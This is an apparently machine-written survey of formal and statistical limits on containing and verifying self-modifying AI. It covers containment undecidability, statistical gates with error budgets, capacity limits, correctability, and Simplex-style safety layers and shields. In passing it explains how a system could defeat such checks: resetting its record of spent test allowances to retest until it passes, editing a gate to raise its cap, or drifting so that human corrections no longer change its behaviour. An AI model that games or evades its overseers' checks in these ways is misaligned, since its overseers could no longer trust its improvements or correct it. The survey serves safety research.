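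Developers can fix this by keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally running a longer test. In this example, a limit slightly more than twice as long reveals all the late solutions. If the developers ran the longer test after every second change, they would find that the new program solved eight tasks and the original ten. They could then go back to the original, provided they had kept it and tested it under the longer limit too.

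A longer test also has a fixed length, so the same construction works against it with a longer delay. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the testing schedule. Longer tests also don't help detect losses that don't depend on time. If a benchmark contains no malware requests, running it for a week will not reveal that an agent has stopped refusing them.

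### Whether containment is incomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the best-known use of the halting problem in AI safety, came earlier and made a stronger claim. It considers a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A second function, Control, stops the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

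No program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether running a program will harm people. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then harms people if T halts. This program causes harm exactly when T halts, so a function that decided harm in every case would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The conclusion about containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Their control strategy has to prevent every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so it has to be both sound and complete. The theorem doesn't rule out a controller that blocks every harmful run along with some harmless ones. Such a controller would be frustrating to use, but most people would call the system contained. The paper's title omits this possibility, as does the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control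 superintelligent machines*.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. The second assumption matters because a program can carry out very complicated calculations and still have no way to harm anyone. A spreadsheet, for example, cannot flood a control room unless someone connects it to a valve. The researchers argue that any channel of communication is risky because a superintelligence might manipulate the people who read its answers. That fear is reasonable, but it is a claim about people and machines that they assume rather than prove.

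Fox raises a different objection, that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, whereas containment may also depend on how the program computes it. A machine could write a secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, then erase it and output something harmless. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, though he expects it is undecidable. His objection does not affect the proof about harm, which reduces the halting problem to Harm without using Rice's theorem.

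In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider takes the strong reading further and argues that several such limits together prove containment impossible. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every situation. These are separate conditions, since a limit like the pump's holds whether or not anyone can predict the controller. Haider also cites the command "Disobey this order", which no system can consistently obey, but an engineer can avoid giving contradictory orders. Haider's advice to use partial verification, monitoring and human oversight is sensible and does not depend on the impossibility claim.

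### Safety as never being wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

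The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that evaluates whether programs always halt. One can write a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot output "halts", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this proof, so a human can solve a problem that A cannot, which means that A is not an AGI by the third definition.

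The proof is correct, but it does not establish what the title would normally mean, because of how it defines its terms. Under its definitions, a system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison is "safe", but a harmless weather forecaster that is sometimes wrong is not. The definition of AGI is also so strict that a system able to solve every other problem in the world would fail it because of one question about itself.

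The human's advantage also comes entirely from trusting that A is safe. Someone who doubts that A is safe cannot complete the proof, and another AI that assumed A was safe could complete it as easily as a person could. The result therefore doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does.

The published version, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the theorem much better. It also acknowledges that the results concern the worst case and adds a theorem that bears directly on gates. If an accurate, trusted checker always halts, never enters a harmful state, and judges whether other programs do, then there is some instance that a person can provably solve but the checker cannot. The checker is therefore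 incomplete, as the theorem about gates would lead one to expect, but the result does not imply that it is dangerous.

A time limit does not fully remove the problem. For any T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that a person can quickly prove will not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. The gate with fixed limits avoids this because it always has more time than the candidates it tests.

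### Who checks the checker

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He treats safety as a property of what a program computes, and self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and leaves unsafe the program that never answers anything. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves that program's safety status unchanged.

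He then draws the corollary that, even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This does not follow, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule deletes all its answers except the one to input 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is correct for every safe program. Whether the original program is safe is undecidable, but in the corollary he assumes this is already known.

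The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and its successor runs the old program on input 1 before giving that output. A safe program then has a safe successor only if it halts on input 1, which is undecidable. So the difficulty depends on the rule, which a designer can choose. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting self-modification to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the limit in his theorem. His broader conclusion, that only a narrow system can have its safety permanently certified, depends on defining a general system as one that can modify itself without such a restriction.

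He also argues against having one AI supervise another. He reasons that to check a general AI fully, the supervisor must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor does not need to rewrite itself to be able to run or analyse any program. A short proof checker that never changes can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself, and people can verify the checker once. This ends the regress, although the checker will reject some safe changes for lack of a proof.

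His argument is stronger against checkers that only observe behaviour. Suppose a checker tests each version on a finite set of inputs, fixed in advance for that version, and approves any version that handles them all correctly. Then a series of versions can pass every test and fail on every other input, because each version only needs the right answers for its own test set. A checker that also read the code might detect this, but a benchmark score alone could not reveal it.

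Gumbau Mezquita also notes a simpler danger, that a new version may start work before its check is complete and so act for a time without approval. Making it wait prevents this but causes delay.

### Building systems that can be checked

The main reply to all these arguments is that nobody has to check every possible program. Pearson (2016), in an article on an early version of the containment paper for the technology site Motherboard, suggested that people might make an algorithm behave properly from the start even if no other algorithm could predict its behavior. Alfonseca doubted this would be feasible for a superintelligence.

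CSER developed the reply in 2021. Engineers routinely reason about particular programs, and they can write programs that are easier to verify. Formal verification has already succeeded for an operating system. A designer could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People can follow any program with pencil and paper, but they choose which ones for a reason, and an AI could do the same.

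A self-modifying system can be restricted in this way too. Suppose an irrigation controller may change only how many minutes it waters in each hour of the day, and its pump delivers 10 litres a minute. To keep daily use at or below 500 litres, the gate adds up the 24 numbers and rejects any schedule that totals more than 50 minutes. This gate accepts every schedule that meets the limit and no others. The guarantee holds whatever method the controller uses to invent its schedules, even one that nobody understands.

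*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks. It assumes there is a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A standard network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs and run the judge on each output. This takes about a million tests for a 20-bit input but about 10^236 for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, so even a decidable question can require far too many tests to answer in practice.

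Putting a network inside an agent can also remove the guarantee that it stops. A language model with a limit on how much text it writes always stops, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it declares the task finished might not. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and that the judge remains the hard part. A judge that approves each command separately can still miss a harmful sequence of commands.

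The published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building systems from parts and operations already proved to have the desired property, instead of verifying a finished system. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can verify a safety property across all possible finite machines, even though the property is decidable for each machine alone. He is right, but an engineer needs to cover only the machines on which the system will run. He also makes the more practical objection that checking even one fixed machine can take an unmanageable amount of computation.

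Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted programs and argued that a superintelligence would need unrestricted programs and detailed information about the world to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Its reasoning may need that freedom, but it is less clear that its gate, its permitted changes or the equipment it controls must be unrestricted too. An AI could use any program to search for a vaccine and still be unable to release anything from the laboratory without a person's approval. The theorems do not show how much useful work such restrictions would prevent.

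## Statistical limits on self-modification

A gate can check an irrigation schedule exactly by adding up 24 numbers. To judge a change to a learning system, it usually has only test scores, which depend partly on chance. Statistical methods cannot eliminate chance, but they can limit how often it causes the gate to make a wrong decision over the system's lifetime. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues does this by using a statistical test where Schmidhuber required a proof. Another proposal limits how flexible a system may become, so that it can still learn from the corrections people are able to give it.

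### A test in place of a proof

The Statistical Gödel Machine compares the current version of a system with a candidate, using a score between 0 and 1 that the designers choose beforehand. The candidate's true gain is its expected score minus that of the current version. The gate makes a false acceptance if it adopts a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative, so adopting a change that does nothing counts as an error, just as adopting a harmful one does.

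Each decision follows the same steps:

1. The proposer suggests changes and may try them out on development data as often as it likes.
2. The gate picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate reserves an allowance for error and records it permanently.
4. Only then does the gate draw fresh data and run both versions on it. It installs the candidate if the test succeeds and otherwise keeps the current version.
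5. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its allowance, and restarting the system does not restore it.

Candidates have to be tested on fresh data because a search favors those that scored well by luck. Suppose a proposer tries 100 variants on the same 200 tasks, and each variant has a true success rate of 50% on tasks of that kind. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score about nine percentage points above its true success rate. Its expected score on newly drawn tasks is still 50%.

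A candidate may change the model, the training procedure or the task code. The evaluator, the access to confirmation data, the test and the record of spent allowances form a protected layer that it may not change. If a candidate could reset that record, the system could retake the test until it passed by chance. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) applies the same principle to a working agent. The agent cannot modify any of its safeguards, which include a scan for reward hacking and a check that accepts only edits to the agent's own scaffold.

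### A budget for mistakes

Small chances of error add up over many tests. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits their total by making each test stricter than the last. One of its schedules is

allowance for test k = 0.05 / [k × (k + 1)]

The kth test may have at most a 0.05/[k(k + 1)] chance of a false acceptance, which is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and about 0.00045 for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first K tests add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which stays below 0.05 however many tests the gate runs.

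By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if each test's chance of a false acceptance stays within its allowance, given everything that happened before it, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%. The tests do not have to be independent, which is essential because each candidate depends on which earlier ones the gate accepted. With at least 95% probability, the system's true score never falls, provided the scoring rule stays the same and the gate installs exactly what it tested.

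Stricter tests need more evidence. For the simplest test Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number of paired observations, each of which compares the two versions on one task:

n > (2 / g²) × (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/b))²

Here g is the true gain, a is the allowance and b is the chance of missing the improvement. The following figures are for a true gain of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Test | Allowance | Sufficient observations |
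|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 8,100 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 9,600 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 13,100 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 18,200 |

The number of observations needed rises slowly with the number of tests but steeply as gains get smaller. Detecting a gain of 0.025 would take four times as many observations in every row.

The gate must not check a test of this kind halfway through and stop when the result looks good, but it can do so with a test based on betting. The gate starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the candidate at each task. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the gate's expected wealth cannot grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 0.025. The gate can therefore accept the candidate in the first test as soon as it has $40, but in the tenth test it needs $2,200.

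The guarantee does not ensure any progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one test can favour a candidate, a gate with this kind of budget will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if good proposals never run out. Their upper bound on the expected number of accepted changes is far too large to predict when a real system would stop improving.

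### When the budget is worth its cost

The clearest experiment uses quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The system estimated the areas under 36 curves using one of seven interval counts, from 8 to 64, and its score was the share of curves it estimated to within 0.001. It began with 16 intervals and received 40 proposals to move to a higher or lower count. Screening tested each proposal on eight randomly drawn curves. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs for each gate.

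| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at a constant 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Every run in which screening alone made a false acceptance included a change that lowered the score. Even so, screening alone finished less than two points behind the budget on average, and the budget needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. The simple test at a constant 5% did as well as the budget with fewer evaluations. When the researchers required ten times more accuracy, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the other two methods.

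In further simulations with invented gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented came from accepting changes that had no effect, and it ended with a lower score than the constant test in all four settings. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, the budget accepted 0.32 useful changes per run and the constant test accepted 1.30. Each test could use at most 512 observations, and a change with a true gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the budget's level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test could have raised that 4.6% chance only to 14.6%.

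Testing each change at a constant 5% level does not guarantee a low chance of false acceptance over a long run, and a hundred tests of useless changes could make at least one false acceptance almost certain. Still, these results suggest using the error budget only where a single false acceptance would do serious harm. If a system's owners can easily undo a bad change, ordinary confirmation on fresh data provides most of the benefit.

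Wu and colleagues also applied the budget to a real image classifier, trained on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. In the first round, they trained three copies further at different learning rates and tested the best one on 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only its parent was right on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate, trained from the accepted one, gained 0.43 points on the development data. On fresh draws, only the new candidate was right 401 times and only its parent was right 405 times, and the gate rejected the new candidate.

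On 12,804 other images, the accepted model scored 77.35%, up from 65.36% for the original. The rejected model scored 77.39%, so rejecting it lost only 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. A test at a constant 5% would have made the same two decisions, and two decisions are too few to show how often the gate errs. The experiment mainly shows that the procedure can run from start to finish on a real learning system. Wu and colleagues do not count several earlier runs as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support certifying them.

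### Averages and rare disasters

The budget limits false acceptances, but a correctly accepted change can still be catastrophic. Suppose an agent gives advice on medicines. A new version scores 0.05 higher on 99% of questions, but on the remaining 1% its score drops from 1 to 0 because it recommends a fatal dose. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0395. This is a true improvement by the chosen score, so the gate is right to accept it, and more data would make acceptance more certain. A fatal answer also lowers the average no more than a useless one, since neither can score below 0.

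Designers can reduce this risk by separately checking the tasks that the agent already handles well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, develop such a check for agents that rewrite their scaffold but not their language model. An earlier version of their work had the title Safe Harness. They start from the inequality

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

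Z is the share of tasks on which the current agent fails. L is the contribution to the overall score from improvements on those tasks, and D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks where it succeeds. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a candidate would fix a quarter of those failures, L is 0.10. If D is at most 0.10, changes on the other 60% of tasks can lower the overall score by at most 0.06, so the candidate gains at least 0.04 overall.

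A limit on the average change still allows large losses on small groups of tasks. If D is at most 0.02, a group that makes up 4% of the successful tasks could lose half its score, and a group of 2% could lose all of it. Cai and colleagues therefore also consider a limit on the average change among the worst-affected tasks, for example the worst 1%. This would catch the fatal doses, and it protects every group at least as large as the chosen share. In the worst case, though, estimating the change in the worst 1% to a given accuracy takes on the order of 100 times as many observations as estimating the overall average. No practical test would detect a disaster on one question in a million.

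### How strict checking can halt improvement

Like Wu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee for a whole series of changes, but theirs also covers the amount of improvement. Their gate calculates a minimum gain for each change before accepting it. With high probability, the total gain is at least the sum of these minimums, even though later changes depend on earlier ones.

They also find a score above which this gate cannot approve any change. Suppose an agent scores 0.95, failing 5% of its tasks, and the gate permits an average change of 0.05 on the tasks it passes. The gate has to set aside 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for possible losses, and perhaps another 0.03 for errors in its estimates. The agent can gain at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.0775 set aside, so the gate will reject even a candidate that fixes every failure and breaks nothing.

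A better rule measures how much each candidate loses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, and it can approve improvements above the ceiling. But it still needs more evidence as the agent approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable procedure needs at least twice as many runs each time the remaining gap halves. They also prove that one procedure is sufficient, but it needs four times as many tasks and four times as many repetitions per task for each halving.

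In their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, a gate missed improvements for lack of evidence. Agents proposed 288 changes to their scaffold, and about a third met the target for improvement, according to estimates from a separate audit. Only two passed the gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each set of conditions. For one rejected change, repeated runs later confirmed an overall gain of at least 0.0556 on the audit tasks. The gate's estimate of that change's contribution on failed tasks was 0.1458, but with so few tasks the lower confidence bound was only 0.0378, below the target of 0.05.

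An accepted change can also leave an agent unable to improve further. Cai and colleagues construct two worlds with the same four tasks. In both, the initial agent solves one task and its first change adds a second. In one world, the improved agent then finds a change that solves a third task. In the other, none of its later proposals has any effect. All the evidence available before the first change is identical in both worlds, so no test of that change can distinguish them. The Gödel machine's target theorem would account for the later changes, but a statistical gate that compares only the present scores of two versions cannot.

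### Agents that affect their own tests

These guarantees depend on tasks and scores that do not change with the agent. But people may give a better coding agent harder problems. Cai and colleagues show that if an accepted change shifts 3% of the mix of tasks, up to 0.03 of the promised gain may disappear, and the designers would have to know the size of the shift in advance. If measured scores can differ from true scores by up to 0.03 on any task, a measured gain has to exceed 0.06 to guarantee a real one.

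*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) treats this dependence as its central problem. Its system, SEA, keeps the language model frozen and changes the scaffold and a small component that steers the model. Most guarantees for learning systems assume that the data, the evaluator and the available programs come from outside the learner, but an agent that improves itself may produce all three. Sengupta points out that when an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the agent may still improve without the certificate.

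SEA's gate for scaffold changes builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain, and subtracts a penalty for how far the change shifts the distribution of scores. The penalty is correct only if the designers know how strongly changes to the agent affect its data. The gate can also allow a small loss, and these losses can add up over repeated changes, as they can in the approval of medical software.

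Sengupta instead sets the allowance for test k at the total divided by 3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1). These allowances shrink more slowly in the long run than those in the schedule above, although the tenth is smaller. He notes that replacing 3.39 with 2 looks reasonable but makes the allowances add up to more than the total, so a supposed 5% budget would be about 8.5%. A simple arithmetic mistake in the protected layer can therefore invalidate the guarantee without causing any visible fault.

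Sengupta proves no new theorem for SEA and leaves open whether its components are safe in combination. On 52 programming tasks from SWE-bench, the full system solved 28, up from 24, with one language model and 34, up from 29, with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the gate based on Wu and colleagues' work out of the live system because it took too long, so these results are not evidence for that gate.

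A smaller observation does support testing changes before adopting them. Roughly half of SEA's proposed code edits failed to apply, apparently because the model had copied formatting marks into them. The system tested the obvious repair, removing the marks, on 34 recorded failures and fixed none of them.

### Capacity and the ability to learn

A self-modifying system may become worse at learning even if every accepted change raises its score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this risk through capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a system could fit.

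The main measure of capacity here is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of cases if, for every possible way of labelling them, some rule in the family gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. For example, the rules "unsafe above temperature t" can label a single temperature either way, but they cannot label the lower of two temperatures unsafe and the higher one safe, so their VC dimension is 1. For rules based on the sign of a polynomial in one variable, the VC dimension is the polynomial's degree plus one.

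Suppose supervisors correct a controller by labelling 20 different temperatures safe or unsafe. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of labels. A polynomial of degree 2 can switch between "safe" and "unsafe" at most twice as the temperature rises, so polynomials of this degree can produce only 382 of those sets. If the labels were random, the chance that one of these polynomials could match them all would be about 0.04%. A match is therefore good evidence of a real pattern that will also hold for other temperatures. Polynomials of degree 19 can produce every set of labels, so a match with one of them is no evidence that it will label the next temperature correctly.

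A system can reach that point by small steps that all look beneficial. Raising the degree by one never worsens the best possible fit to the present data and often improves it, so a gate that tests only fit may approve one increase after another. Eventually the system can reproduce all 20 corrections as isolated exceptions and behave as before everywhere else. Language-model agents can follow a similar path as they add memories, code templates and planning steps, each of which improves results on the visible tests.

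### The boundedness theorem

Wang and colleagues consider every predictor that a system could adopt under its own rules for accepting changes. They prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for reliable learning from any data source if and only if the full set of these predictors has a finite VC dimension.

If the dimension is finite, enough data will bring the measured errors of all predictors in the collection close to their true errors simultaneously, so the learner can safely choose the one with the lowest measured error. If the dimension is infinite, for any number of examples m the collection shatters some set of 2m cases. Suppose these cases are equally likely and their labels are random. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the cases and can only guess the others, so its average error is at least 25%. Increasing m does not help, because the collection also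 shatters larger sets.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to the collection of all versions the system can reach, not just to each version separately. For instance, a system that uses a single fixed lookup table at any given time has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, but if it can replace that table with any other, the collection of all possible tables has infinite VC dimension.

The theorem is correct but less restrictive than it sounds. A system with one gigabyte of modifiable memory can implement at most 2^(8 billion) predictors, so its VC dimension cannot exceed 8 billion. Every system with fixed memory therefore satisfies the theorem's condition, although the guarantee might require billions of examples. Learning is sometimes possible even with an infinite VC dimension. A weaker standard in learning theory allows the amount of data needed to depend on how complicated the right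 answer is, and the class of polynomials of all degrees is learnable by that standard. In practice, the important quantity is capacity relative to the amount of data.

The result that self-improvement destroys learnability also depends on a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues prove it for agents whose utility includes a bonus for capacity itself and that can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening the fit. An agent that values only performance might stop adding capacity once doing so no longer improved performance.

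### Two conditions for accepting a change

The rule that Wang and colleagues propose accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The new version's error on separate validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2e + t.
- All the predictors available to the new version belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here t is the smallest improvement worth having. The margin e allows for luck and is proportional to √[(K + ln(1/d)) / n], where n is the number of validation examples and d is the accepted chance that the margin is too small.

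For example, suppose n = 100,000, d = 0.05 and t = 0.01, with the constant of proportionality set to 1 for illustration. If K is 50, e is about 0.023, and a change has to reduce the measured error by about 5.6 percentage points. A system with a 20% error rate could pass by reaching 14.4%. If K is 5,000, the required reduction is about 46 points, so the same system could never pass. A higher cap lets the system represent more but makes improvements harder to confirm.

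With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least t, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 20%, the best predictor in the permitted family has an error of 5%, and t is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes. Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, the gate can reuse the same validation data for every change, because the margin covers the entire family. This works only if the designers choose the family and the thresholds before they see the validation data.

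The rule can't be applied to large language models in its current form, because they have so many parameters that the margin would block every change. Yet these models often learn well from limited data, for reasons that worst-case theory does not capture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding usable measures of capacity that remain valid when a system changes several parts at once is an open problem. Their rule also depends on a protected layer, because an agent able to edit the gate could raise K.

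### Safety as staying correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) later built on their own work in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, arguing more broadly that tests of behaviour certify only the present version of a self-modifying system. They want such a system to remain teachable, meaning that after any permitted series of changes it can still absorb new human information, including corrections, and apply it generally.

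In one described case, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections. As it repeatedly adjusts its own learning rule, the weight it gives to corrections falls towards zero. It still performs well and processes every correction, but the corrections no longer change what it does. An ordinary safety test might miss this because the present behaviour is acceptable. This can happen even if the system has no wish to resist its supervisors.

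Their experiment provides little support for it. They trained a classifier on an artificial task, once with a cap on total updating and once well past that cap, then gave both versions the same limited correction.

| Measure | Capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
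| Accuracy gained from the correction | 0.50 ± 0.39 points | 0.44 ± 0.33 points |

The gap between test and training loss nearly doubled, but the increase is smaller than the reported spread. The difference in how much the classifiers gained from correction is also smaller than the reported spread. Both versions used the same family of predictors, so the experiment tested a limit on training rather than a cap on capacity. Neither classifier chose its own changes. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a small illustration of the mechanism.

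The link between capacity and teachability is also weaker than the argument suggests. A system with too much capacity can memorise corrections as exceptions. But the researchers also warn that a system may discard concepts such as consent or deception because they do not help its score, and then be unable to represent corrections that involve them. A cap would not prevent this loss of capacity, and a tight cap might encourage it by forcing the system to make room for whatever raises its score.

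Wang and colleagues consider the objection that hard limits on action are safer than teachability. They reply that such limits may control what a system does now without ensuring that people can still correct it. That is true, but a limit outside the system does not have to weaken as the system changes. The physical limit on a pump's flow, for instance, holds even if the controller has stopped learning. Correction, by contrast, comes too late for irreversible harm. Wang and colleagues require acceptable behaviour now as well as correctability later, so their title overstates their position.

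Their most practical proposal is a minimum level of correctability. Before accepting a change, the gate would apply a fixed set of corrections to a copy of the new version and measure the effect on cases outside that set. Suppose the corrections fix 60% of similar errors in the old version but only 35% in the new one. The gate would reject the new version even if it performed better. This test still measures behaviour, though after correction, and its results are as subject to luck as any other score. A gate that used it repeatedly would need to allow for error here too.

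A system that learns readily from its supervisors may also learn readily from everyone else. The coding models that almost stopped refusing to write malware, for example, did so while learning from harmless problems. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some of a system's capacity for corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up. This would help only if the system could also tell whose corrections to accept, or if its protected layer could enforce that restriction.

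## A verified safety layer around an unverified system

Control engineers build limits that are more flexible than the one on the pump's flow but still hold no matter how the controller changes. They leave the capable part of a system unverified and verify only a small, simple layer that controls what the capable part is allowed to do. This suits self-modification because the proof covers only the layer and does not have to be redone when the rest of the system changes.

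### Taking over in time

The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the machine. It performs well and may use machine learning, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The baseline controller is a simpler fallback that engineers certify in advance.
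- The decision module, which they also certify in advance, chooses which controller is in charge.

The decision module must hand over control before a safety violation becomes unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint now, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Because the module checks only at intervals, it must switch with enough margin that the system cannot leave the recoverable states before the next check.

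Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and the module decides every 0.1 seconds.

stopping distance = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

distance covered in one cycle = 20 × 0.1 = 2 m

switching distance = 40 + 2 = 42 m

If the car is 43 m from the obstacle at a check, the advanced controller can keep control, because the car will be 41 m away at the next check and can still stop. If the car is 41 m away, one more cycle would bring it to 39 m, which is too close. The switching distance is therefore 42 m. This ignores any acceleration within the cycle. If the advanced controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the switching distance would be about 43.2 m.

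The calculation doesn't depend on how the advanced controller reasons. The controller could hold contradictory beliefs, as NARS does, or have just rewritten itself. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either, since the module never has to rely on a successor's conclusions. But the guarantee covers only collisions with the physical obstacle, so a controller whose goals have drifted could still take its passengers to the wrong destination.

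Some aircraft already have a fallback of this kind. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its safety controller, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The fallback does not always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before allowing a command, the decision module confirms that the baseline controller has a safe plan for the situation that would follow. If there is no such plan, the module carries out the last plan that passed the check. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

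The drawback is that the module can be too cautious. As *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out, the switching rule is only as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable states. If they know those states only roughly, they have to leave a wide margin, and the module will interrupt the better controller even when there is no danger. In the terms used for gates, the module is sound but incomplete.

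Engineers now propose the same arrangement for controllers built on large pretrained models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as separating capability from authority, so that the learned controller proposes actions but can affect the physical system only under certain conditions.

### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a layer that blocks a reinforcement learning agent's actions when they are too risky and lets the agent choose among the rest. It can operate during training, when the agent makes most of its errors.

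*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software built a mathematical model of the grid and combined it with the safety requirement to stay out of the lava. For every position and action, it calculated the risk of breaking that requirement. The researchers trained one agent with a risk threshold of 0.01, one with 0.001, and one with no shield.

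The threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of sliding the agent one tile towards the lava. Next to the lava, a single slide is fatal. One tile further away, it takes two slides in a row, with a probability of 1%, and two tiles further away, it takes three, with a probability of 0.1%. On this rough count, the stricter threshold adds one tile of distance.

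Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and broke the safety requirement only a few times. The unshielded agent kept breaking the requirement throughout training but still reached a reasonable reward, so someone looking only at its score would have missed the violations.

This shield had an accurate model of the grid, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the system learned how its surroundings behave. The shield prevented all violations once the learned models were well calibrated, but some occurred earlier in training. Even at the end, the policy was unsafe without the shield, because the agent had learned to earn rewards under the shield's protection and had not learned to be cautious itself.

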